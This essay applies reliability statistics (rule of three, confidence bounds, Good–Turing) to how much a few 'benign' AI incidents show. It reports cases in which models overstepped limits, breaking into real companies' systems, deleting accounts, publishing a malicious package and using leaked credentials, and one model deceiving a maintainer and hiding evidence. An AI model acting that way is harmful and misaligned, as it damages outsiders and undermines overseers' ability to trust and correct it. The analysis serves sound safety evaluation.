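# How much confidence a handful of benign AI incidents can justify

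## What is a benign AI incident, and what is it taken to show?

AI companies run their models an enormous number of times in training, testing and work for customers. In a small number of those runs, a model does something that neither its developer nor its user sanctioned, such as entering a computer system unrelated to its task. An AI incident is a run of this kind that somebody noticed and recorded. Investigators then try to work out why the model acted as it did. They judge the incident benign if they find no aim beyond the assigned task and no concealment, and malign if the model pursued an aim of its own against its overseers or hid what it did. People may conclude that a model is safe when it has run millions of times and its few known incidents all look benign. Statisticians and reliability engineers have long worked with records in which failures are rare and the next one may be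 serious, and their methods help to show how much confidence such a record can justify.

### Four incidents in 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a record of this kind on 30 July 2026. Before it releases a model, the company tests how well the model can attack computer systems, usually with a capture-the-flag exercise. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases from a review of 141,006 test runs. In each, a model had reached the open internet and gained access to a real organisation's systems.

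In September Anthropic added a fourth case, which its first search had missed, and reported a much wider scan. The scan covered about 481 million transcripts, the logs of what a model wrote and did. An automated first pass looked for signs of internet access, and a Claude model then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

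One outside firm built all the exercises involved. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. None of the prompts limited where a model could look for the flag, and the models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public versions.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from its fictional target and came across a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and attacked it. This happened in four runs. In the run Anthropic examined most closely, the model downloaded the email addresses of all the site's users, deleted a user account and copied chat histories before it lost access.

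Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, because a document in its exercise indicated that someone at the fictional company would install a package of that name. PyPI took the package down in less than an hour, but fifteen outside systems had already installed it. One of them leaked a security vendor's credentials, which the model used to enter the vendor's live database.

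An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It searched the internet for the target and broke into a third party's system instead, then stopped once it recognised a real company. In the last case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but the command to do so did not work. It then entered a third party's machine, collected passwords and read one person's private information.

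That makes seven runs by four models. Anthropic groups the four Opus 4.7 runs together, and so counts four incidents.

### Harm and motive

Anthropic called the incidents serious and the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models had not acted as their developer intended. It found recklessness, meaning that models were willing to continue the task even where this could cause harm. It also found biased reasoning, in which models explained away evidence that their surroundings were real or interpreted it in whatever way let them continue. This judgment was harsher than the one in July, when the company thought the cases were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. In both reports, Anthropic found no model pursuing a goal of its own. It also found no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. Its assessment of the Opus 4.6 case was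 only preliminary.

So the four incidents are benign only in motive, in the way that a courier who runs a red light to deliver a parcel on time bears no malice towards the pedestrian he hits. They were not harmless, because strangers lost control of their data and at least one lost an account.

The opposite combination occurred in the same summer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran cybersecurity exercises 122 times with seven models and deliberately gave them internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model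 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that the model rewrote the code's history to remove evidence and passed off the malware as an accident. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI (2026) concluded that the incident caused no real-world harm but still called it serious.

This incident is malign if incidents are classified by conduct, because the model hid what it had done, though it would count as reassuring if they were classified by damage. It is still an awkward case. The model was trying throughout to solve its exercise, and the people it tried to deceive were outsiders, so an investigator who asked only about ultimate aims might group it with Anthropic's four incidents.

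The lack of a hostile aim also doesn't imply much concern for other people, so an incident can be judged benign even if the model was indifferent to harming them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated replays of the AISI case, the model often kept attacking in situations where, when asked, it said the attack would harm a real person.

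### Two inferences with different denominators

People can draw two conclusions from a record like Anthropic's. The first is that the model seldom fails, since there were very few incidents among very many runs (the argument from rarity). The second is that the model's failures are benign and it has no tendency to turn against its overseers, since every known incident was benign (the argument from benign cases).

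The argument from rarity and the argument from benign cases use different denominators. The argument from rarity divides incidents by trials, where a trial is one run that could have ended in the failure under study. If every transcript in the September scan counts as a trial, seven bad runs in 481 million come to about one in 69 million. If only the 141,006 runs of the July review count, the six bad runs found then come to about one in 23,500. The argument from benign cases divides benign incidents by all known incidents, which gives four out of four. Another hundred million uneventful transcripts would lower the measured incident rate but would not change the share of incidents that were benign.

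An overseer would most like to know the rate of malign incidents, which is the incident rate multiplied by the share of incidents that are malign. If one run in 10,000 produces an incident and one incident in ten is malign, then one run in 100,000 produces a malign incident, and a billion runs would produce about 10,000 of them. Someone who investigated only the first four incidents could easily find that all four were benign.

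Developers and testers reason along these lines, usually with hedges. In July Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism", partly because it saw the failures as mainly operational and partly because its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real target, but it warned in the same report against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, gives four reasons for thinking that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. One is experience with earlier Anthropic models, and the others concern how the company trains its models and what its direct assessment of them found. AISI observed that the overwhelming majority of its 122 runs went as intended, but added that it could not yet tell how likely the bad behaviour was in other settings.

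### From a count to a failure rate

Estimating a failure rate from a count of incidents requires a model of how failures arise. The standard choice is the binomial model, which assumes that every trial has the same probability of failure and that the outcome of one trial doesn't affect any other. Under this model, if a system fails on average once in 1,000 runs, then 1,000 runs have about a 37 per cent chance of producing no failures, a 37 per cent chance of producing exactly one, and a 26 per cent chance of producing two or more. A thousand runs without a failure would therefore be unsurprising for such a system.

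An upper confidence bound is the highest failure rate that the data do not reject at a chosen level of confidence. If a system gets through 300 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent bound is about 1 per cent, because a system with a higher failure rate would do this less than one time in twenty. A true rate of half a per cent would produce the same clean record about 22 per cent of the time, and a true rate of one in a million would produce it almost always, so the bound is not a best guess of the rate. The bound alone also does not establish a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 1 per cent, because that probability depends also on what one thought before the test.

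Both assumptions of the binomial model look doubtful for runs of an AI system. The four Opus 4.7 runs started from the same exercise and ended at the same company, so they are hardly independent. The probability of failure can also change enormously with the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. Seven bad runs in 481 million transcripts, most of which came from quite different work, would not have suggested such a high rate.

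We therefore need to separate trials from opportunities, which are trials where the conditions that would bring out the behaviour were present. A model that summarises a document on a machine with no network connection cannot break into a real company, so ten million such runs provide no evidence about what it would do with a connection. Even an open connection may not be enough, since in three of Anthropic's four cases the model had also lost its target or failed to get the flag from it. Anthropic does not know how often conditions such as an impossible task or unclear authorisation arise in ordinary use, but it expects the behaviour to be unlikely there because ordinary users are not instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That argument is about conditions, and it could be right or wrong however many clean transcripts there are.

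### From benign cases to a benign disposition

The argument from benign cases concludes with a claim about a model's disposition, which is what it tends to do under stated conditions, including conditions it has rarely or never met. A wine glass, for example, is fragile even while it stands in a cupboard, and ten years there without a crack are very little evidence of what would happen if it fell.

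Investigators can sometimes find the relevant conditions by experiment. Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 transcript with small changes. When the transcript was unchanged, the model engaged with the real company's site in about 69 per cent of replays, though often only to read from it. Adding a registration record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed that figure, but adding an operator's note that access was prohibited reduced it to zero. The original incident had shown only that the model was willing to go ahead. The replays showed that it would do so even against a company it knew to be real, as long as it assumed it had permission, and that it would stop when told it had none.

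A hostile disposition might also be conditional. For instance, a model could work against its overseers only when it was confident that nobody was watching. Until it met such a situation, all its incidents would be benign.

How far a benign incident should change someone's mind depends on their prior and the likelihood ratio. The prior is the probability they gave a hypothesis before counting the incident as evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. Suppose that either all of a model's incidents are benign or one in five is malign. Investigators pick an incident at random and correctly judge it benign. That result had a probability of 1 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second, so the likelihood ratio is 1.25 in favour of the first. A person who began by giving the all-benign hypothesis a probability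 of 50 per cent should now give it about 56 per cent, and a person who began at 10 per cent should move to about 12 per cent.

These updates are small because a model that produces some malign incidents would still produce benign ones most of the time. If the rival hypothesis is instead that the model turns malign only in conditions it has not yet met, a benign incident is certain under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is then exactly 1, so neither person has reason to change their confidence.

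## How low a failure rate can a nearly clean record demonstrate?

The argument from rarity depends on the highest failure rate that a clean or nearly clean record leaves open. A short calculation with the binomial model gives this rate, and with hundreds of millions of runs it can look very reassuring. But in the 1990s, aviation engineers concluded from the same calculation that no practical amount of testing could show their software to be safe enough.

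### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each run. It gets through one run with probability 1 − p, and through n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record of this length would occur exactly one time in twenty:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

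Taking the nth root of both sides gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For a different confidence level, we replace 0.05 with α, the chance of error we are willing to accept, which gives p = 1 − α^(1/n).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is about 3/n. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand called this the rule of three in a 1983 paper. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), the surgeon Eypasch urged colleagues to learn it. The rule works well even for short records. After 20 operations without a complication, it gives a bound of 15 per cent, and the exact formula gives 14 per cent.

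Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No patient in any series lost a limb or died from a major blood vessel injury, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% because some of the series were so small. The highest bound corresponds to only about 25 operations.

A clean record can be compatible with a new product being much worse than the old one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, retell an example from the 1983 paper, in which 167 patients received a new contrast agent and none had a reaction. The existing agent caused about 1.5 reactions per 1,000 patients. The upper bound on the new agent's reaction rate is 1.8 per cent, twelve times the old rate. The old agent would also have caused no reactions in a group of 167 patients about 78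 per cent of the time. Doctors would have needed about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show that the new agent was at least as safe.

### Planning a test

Engineers use the same equation in the other direction. In a reliability demonstration, they choose a failure rate and a confidence level first, and then work out how many passes they need:

n = ln α / ln(1 − p)

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 runs takes 2,995 runs without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate therefore requires about ten times as many runs. Raising the confidence level from 95 to 99 per cent has a much smaller effect, increasing the 2,995 runs to 4,603.

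A zero-failure test often rejects systems that meet the requirement. If the permitted failure rate is one in 1,000, a system that fails half that often has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 2,995 runs without a failure. Even a system with a tenth of the permitted failure rate fails the test about a quarter of the time. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a system must have a failure rate about 28 times lower than the permitted one.

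Testers can reduce this problem by planning a longer test and allowing a few failures. If they run about 9,150 trials and accept up to four failures, a pass still demonstrates a rate below one in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. The system at half the permitted rate now passes about 52 per cent of the time, and the one at a tenth of that rate almost always passes.

Testers have to fix the test plan in advance, however. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, points out that the usual intervals need replacing when the data determine when testing stops. Suppose a tester restarts the count after every failure and stops at the first unbroken stretch of 2,995 passes. Any system that ever works will eventually pass, and one that fails twice in 1,000 runs, double the permitted rate, would do so after about 200,000 runs on average.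 Testers who want to stop whenever they like can use confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid at every sample size at once but are wider.

No plan of either kind can establish a failure rate of exactly zero, because 3/n stays above zero however large n becomes.

### Records with a few failures

Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson extended the method in 1934 to records that include failures. If we have seen k failures in n runs, we find the value of p that makes the probability of k or fewer failures equal to 0.05. With four failures, we calculate that probability by adding the binomial probabilities of zero, one, two, three and four failures. The equation has no neat solution when k is above zero, but a computer can solve it easily.

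For rare failures there is again a shortcut. When n is large and p is small, the binomial probabilities depend almost entirely on the expected number of failures, m = np. They are then very close to those of the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. The equation becomes:

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ/k!) = 0.05

The bound is m/n, so we need only one numerator for each number of failures.

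| Failures seen | Numerator m for a 95% bound | Bound divided by observed rate | Runs needed to show less than 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | – | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 4.7 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 3.1 | about 6,300 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 2.6 | about 7,750 |
| 4 | 9.15 | 2.3 | about 9,150 |

The first failure raises the bound by 58 per cent. Each later failure raises it by a smaller percentage, and the bound gradually gets closer to the observed rate.

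A more familiar method, which treats the count as normally distributed, sets the upper bound too low when failures are few. For four failures it gives a numerator of about 7.3 instead of 9.15, and for no failures it gives zero, which would mean that a clean record proves the failure rate is zero. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised earlier estimates for driverless cars for using this approximation with low crash counts. Published two-sided 95 per cent intervals can also mislead when there are no events, because the upper end is then a 97.5 per cent bound, as GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains. Its numerator is about 3.7 instead of 3.

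Anthropic's September scan found four incidents in about 481 million transcripts. Dividing the table's value for four incidents, 9.15, by 481 million gives an upper bound of about 1.9 incidents per 100 million transcripts, a little over twice the observed rate of 0.8 per 100 million.

The figure depends on the two assumptions of the binomial model, which look doubtful here, and on the scan having missed nothing. It also depends on what we count. Counting the seven bad runs separately raises the numerator to about 13.1 and the bound to 2.7 per 100 million. Changing the denominator has a much larger effect. Six bad runs in the 141,006 cybersecurity tests of the July review give a bound of about 8.4 per 100,000, roughly 3,000 times higher. The choice of which runs to include therefore matters far more than the allowance for chance.

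The rule of three can also give too low a bound when people apply it to a particular kind of failure because they noticed it was missing from the record. Suppose there are 100 possible kinds, each with a true rate of 4/n. Each has about a 2 per cent chance of not appearing in n runs, so one or two will probably be missing by luck. The rule of three would put the upper bound for those kinds at 3/n, below their true rate. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, discuss a corrected bound of ln(M/α)/n, where M is the number of possible kinds and 1 − α is the confidence level. For 100 kinds at 95 per cent confidence, this is about 7.6/n.

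This correction requires a known limit on the number of kinds. Colombi and colleagues prove that, without one, no useful bound can be valid in every case if it ignores the observed pattern of events. They offer bounds that use the pattern, under a mild condition on how common the kinds are in total. The ways an AI agent could misbehave are hard to list in advance, so a record that contains some kinds of incident provides less information about the missing kinds than the rule of three implies.

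### What 95 per cent confidence means

The 95 per cent describes the method used to calculate the bound. Kalra and Paddock explain in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that if we repeated the test many times and calculated a new interval each time, 95 per cent of those intervals would contain the true rate. Once a particular test has given a bound of, say, 1 per cent, the true rate is either below 1 per cent or it isn't.

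If a hundred models each fail in 1.1 per cent of runs and each is given a 300-run test, about four will get through without a failure. The testers will report with 95 per cent confidence that each of those four has a failure rate below 1 per cent, and all four reports will be false. The method still gives correct bounds at least 95 per cent of the time, because the other 96 models receive bounds above 1.1 per cent, but someone who hears only about the clean tests will hear only the false reports.

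A bound is also not a best guess of the failure rate, and it does not apply to conditions that the test did not sample.

Adding the bounds for a system's components can overstate its risk. Suppose every run of a system uses ten components and 1,000 runs have produced no failures. The bound for each component is 0.3 per cent, and the ten bounds add up to 3 per cent. But the whole system has also run 1,000 times without failure, so its bound is only 0.3 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because pessimism builds up in this way. Winkler, Smith and Fryback similarly warn that deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later decisions. They prefer to use all the available information to describe the full range of plausible rates, which requires a prior.

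### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aircraft makers must meet a standard of less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Such a strict standard is reasonable when many aircraft fly for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, and each adds to the risk.

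By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine. Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) by calculating how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, the average wait is 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still leave a wait of 114 years.

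Butler and Finelli also looked for ways to avoid so much testing, such as finding and fixing faults and then extrapolating from the improvement. In one program they examined, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent after the first fix to less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation standard after 23 fixes. But at ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

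The common faults turn up first, as Littlewood and Strigini found in the records of a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in every 5,000 years of execution. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free running before the fix cannot automatically count in full as evidence that the repaired program is reliable.

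Redundancy does not remove the problem, because showing that joint failures are rare enough takes about as much testing as showing that the complete system is reliable. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the majority output controls the aircraft. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

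According to Littlewood and Strigini, a program that has run for t hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another t hours without one, if we know nothing else about it. Someone who wants even odds of a billion more clean hours must therefore first observe a billion. This result uses a particular Bayesian representation of ignorance, but they say classical methods usually agree to within a factor of ten unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs.

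Butler and Finelli allow that testing can still demonstrate a low failure rate for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops from over a million years to 16 days. They set this exception aside because a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs every second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

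AI developers can do this kind of testing more easily than aircraft makers, because they can run many copies of a model at once. Demonstrating a rate below one failure in a billion runs would take about 3 billion clean runs, which is only about six times the number of transcripts in Anthropic's scan.

With so much data, other weaknesses matter more than the number of trials. Littlewood and Strigini observed in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then concern the test harness, which supplies the system's inputs and surroundings, and the oracle, which decides whether the system behaved correctly. Both went wrong in Anthropic's case. A configuration error in the harness connected the models to the internet, and the company's first search of its records missed one of the four incidents.

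Littlewood and Strigini also denied ever setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, although other writers had credited them with figures such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the confidence required and the testing budget.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars offer a test of these calculations. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers, and one company has now come close to that distance. The calculation treats each mile as a trial and a death as a failure. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so by the test-length formula, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per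 hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google had 55 test cars, which had covered about 1.3 million miles.

That distance would show only that the cars are no more deadly than human drivers. If they were 20 per cent safer, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of showing it. Testing for less severe failures takes much less driving because they are more common. About 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the cars' rate of reported injuries is no higher than that of human drivers.

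Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its figures for its five cities add up to about 271 million, just short of Kalra and Paddock's total. With no deaths, 271 million miles would give an upper bound of about 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost exactly the human benchmark. With one death, the bound would rise to 1.75, and Waymo would need about 435 million miles in total to bring it back down to the benchmark.

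Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse than its benchmark for human drivers. This is strong evidence about severe crashes as a group, but it doesn't establish the death rate, because the group combines fatal crashes with more common ones that people survive.

The death count also depends on which deaths are included. In August 2026, after the period covered by these figures, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles are involved. Counting every death in a crash involving a Waymo against the company would therefore be harsher than the national benchmark, while counting only the deaths its cars caused would be more lenient.

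Kalra and Paddock's benchmark, the death rate for all American roads, may not suit Waymo's cars, which Quartz (2026) notes drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Crash reporting also differs. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) says in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that around half of all human crashes go unreported, whereas driverless-car companies long had to report even minor scrapes. IIHS researchers had to clean up the crash reports before they could make a realistic comparison.

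Kalra and Paddock thought test-driving could not demonstrate a low enough death rate before companies released the cars to the public. Waymo's mileage doesn't contradict them, since it includes years of carrying passengers on public roads, which exposed the public to the risk before the evidence was available.

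## If every known incident was benign, what follows about the rest?

The argument from benign cases depends on the share of incidents that are malign, so the sample is the incidents themselves. Anthropic's September scan found only four.

### The malign share

Suppose that investigators pick m incidents at random from all those a model produces, and correctly judge every one of them benign. The formula for a clean record of runs then also gives the 95 per cent upper bound on s, the share of incidents that are malign:

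s = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

The rule of three is too rough for such small samples. For four incidents, it gives 75 per cent, while the exact formula gives 53 per cent.

| Incidents, all benign | 95% upper bound on malign share | Chance of this record if one incident in 20 is malign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 | 53% | 81% |
| 10 | 26% | 60% |
| 20 | 14% | 36% |
| 59 | just under 5% | 5% |

If half of a model's incidents were malign, four in a row would still be benign one time in sixteen. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent are malign would take 299 benign incidents and no malign ones.

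Anthropic's four incidents all came from one outside firm's misconfigured exercises, so they were not a random sample. Counting the seven runs separately would lower the bound to 35 per cent, but the four Opus 4.7 runs were hardly independent. The formula also assumes that people notice malign incidents as easily as benign ones, which is doubtful if a model hides what it does.

Some known incidents outside Anthropic's record were malign. Adding the AISI case, in which Mythos 5 covered its tracks, makes one malign incident out of five and raises the bound to 66 per cent. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by a group that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, or 57 per cent, the agent exceeded its task and took some step to deceive. That percentage can't be applied to all incidents, because METR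 set out to collect deliberate misbehaviour, but the catalogue does show that AI agents sometimes hide what they do.

### Why uneventful runs don't help

Uneventful runs don't affect the malign share, so they can't tighten the bound on it. If two models have four benign incidents each, one in 10,000 runs and the other in 10 billion, the upper bound on the malign share is 53 per cent for both, even though the second model has incidents a million times less often.

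The rate of malign incidents can still be very low even if we don't know what share of incidents are malign. Anthropic's scan gave an upper bound of about 1.9 per 100 million transcripts for incidents of every motive, and malign incidents can't be more common than incidents in general. If we count only malign incidents, the scan found none in 481 million transcripts, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.6 per 100 million. This calculation doesn't use the malign share, but it has the same weaknesses as the bound for all incidents.

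The share of incidents that are malign becomes important when a model moves to a setting where incidents are common. In AISI's exercises, agents took unsanctioned action in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 400 malign incidents if half of all incidents were malign, and about eight if one in 100 were.

### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

An AI agent can also fail in a way that nobody had thought to look for. A month after its September report, Anthropic reported four more categories of unsanctioned behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web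 tool. Anthropic considered all of these much less severe than the earlier incidents, with minimal real-world effects.

The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next case will be of a new kind. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it while working to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The estimate is the fraction of cases so far whose kind has appeared exactly once. If you set one case aside, its kind will be missing from the others only if it appeared exactly once. The fraction is therefore how often a case would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest.

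In a set of five incidents, an agent attacked a system outside its task in three, deleted a user's files in one, and used somebody else's password in one. The last two are each the only example of their kind, so the estimated chance that the sixth incident will be of a new kind is two out of five, or 40 per cent.

With so few cases, the estimate is very unstable. A sixth incident would lower it to one in six, or 17 per cent, if it were another file deletion, and raise it to three in six, or 50 per cent, if it were something new. How investigators sort the incidents matters even more. If they group the deletion and the password together as "ignored a restriction", the original five include no single cases and the estimate is zero. If they instead separate the three attacks by method, all five are single cases and the estimate is 100 per cent.

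Anthropic's four incidents have the same problem. In two of them, a model lost its target and broke into an unrelated system, while the attack on the similarly named company and the malicious package were each one of a kind. Sorting the incidents this way gives an estimated 50 per cent chance of a new kind of incident. If they are sorted by motive instead, all four are benign and the estimated chance of an incident with a new motive is zero. That zero isn't reassuring, because the upper bound on the malign share is still 53 per cent.

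*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error of the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case is of a new kind at about 0.61 divided by the number of cases. Taking the square root gives a typical error of about 35 percentage points for five cases and 3.5 points for 500. Even a large sample doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate when the true chance is tiny. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) explains that no method can guarantee a small error relative to the true chance unless we assume something about how common the kinds are.

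The estimate is more useful for very large collections, such as the text used to train language models. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) used it to study factual errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of birthdays. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model trained only on that text should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, because birthdays follow no pattern the model could learn.

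### The most common unseen kind

Good–Turing estimates the combined chance of all the unseen kinds of incident. A 10 per cent chance of something new might come from a thousand kinds that are each extremely rare, or from a single kind that will cause one incident in ten. Colombi and colleagues ask how common the most common unseen kind could be, using a version of the rule of three corrected to allow for many possible kinds.

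They applied their method to mutations in a large database of tumours. New mutations kept appearing at an almost constant rate as the sample grew, so many were evidently still undiscovered. But in the four cancers they examined most closely, the upper bound on the share of patients with any one undiscovered mutation was below 5 per cent, and for breast cancer it was close to 1 per cent.

Colombi and colleagues also simulated ecologists who had to decide when to stop looking for new species. One common rule is to stop when an estimated 99 per cent of individual animals or plants belong to species already found. In one simulated community, ecologists using this rule stopped too early almost every time and missed around 10 per cent of the species present in at least one sample in 200. Rules based on the most common unseen species missed almost none of these species.

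A tumour can contain many mutations at once. If we instead assign each incident to exactly one kind, the problem becomes easier, because the shares of all kinds must add up to 100 per cent. For example, at most ten kinds can each account for 10 per cent of incidents. Painsky (2022) used this fact in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* to derive a bound that holds however many kinds there are.

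Painsky's example is 58 new cancer cases among Māori females under 30 in New Zealand in 2006. A health ministry report distinguished 75 types of cancer, but only 37 occurred in this group. The formula gives an upper bound of about 9 per cent of cases for any one of the missing types. For a record of four incidents, the bound is 59 per cent for any one missing kind, a little higher than the 53 per cent for a kind chosen in advance.

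### How bad the worst case could be

An unseen kind of failure matters most if it is also unusually damaging. Anthropic examined training episodes in which Mythos 5 had recognised a constraint and then justified breaking it. In 42 per cent of them the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check, and in only 0.5 per cent that its surroundings weren't real. Mythos 5 later used that second excuse throughout the malicious package incident, claiming it was in a simulation. Someone who read 59 of the training episodes at random would have had about a 74 per cent chance of never seeing this excuse. The websites in training really were simulated, though, and Anthropic doesn't know how closely the mild cases there relate to the incident.

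A failure of a familiar kind can also be much worse than earlier ones. If five incidents happen in random order, each is equally likely to be the worst, so the fifth has a one-in-five chance of being the worst. After four incidents, the formula used for the malign share also gives a 95 per cent upper bound of 53 per cent on the share of future incidents that will be worse than any so far. Neither calculation limits how much worse a future incident could be.

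That depends on whether losses are heavy-tailed, which means that very large losses are rare but account for much of the total. Suppose one incident in ten causes more than $10,000 of damage. If losses are not heavy-tailed, this share might fall tenfold with every further $10,000, so that only one incident in 10 billion would cause more than $100,000. If they are heavy-tailed, the share might fall tenfold only when the amount becomes ten times larger, so that one incident in 100 would cause more than $100,000 and one in 1,000 more than $1 million.

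The probability that four incidents would each cost less than $10,000 is about 66 per cent with or without heavy tails, so their mildness alone provides no evidence about which case we are in. The exact losses would provide a little evidence. The typical worst loss among four incidents is about $8,000 without heavy tails and $6,000 with them, so the more dangerous system would usually look slightly safer. Among 4,000 incidents, the typical worst loss is about $38,000 without heavy tails and $5.8 million with them.

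Four incidents can't settle whether damage from AI systems is heavy-tailed, but it plausibly could be. Fifteen outside systems installed Mythos 5's package in less than an hour, and the damage depended on who happened to own them. Earlier mild cases had also been a poor guide to how severe later ones could be. Anthropic's reports on its models had already described one that rationalised price-fixing in a business exercise and another that recklessly searched for user credentials. Anthropic concluded that the four incidents involved known kinds of misalignment, but that they had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be.

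### What a detailed investigation adds

All these bounds treat an incident as a single random draw. A defender of the argument from benign cases can reply that investigators learn far more from each incident than its outcome, and Anthropic's work supports this. Its internal research model stopped attacking when it recognised a real company, but when Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it usually went on attacking, so the original outcome may have been lucky. Stronger hints that the internet was real made little difference to Mythos 5's behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

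Anthropic also built a simulated exercise modelled on the package incident. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The program running the exercise tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed exercise would produce. Even so, one incident led to hundreds of informative runs.

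Rerunning an incident mostly provides information about that one situation. If a thousand reruns showed no sign of a hidden aim, the upper bound on how often such signs appear in that situation would be 0.3 per cent, but investigators would still have only four situations from which to judge all the others.

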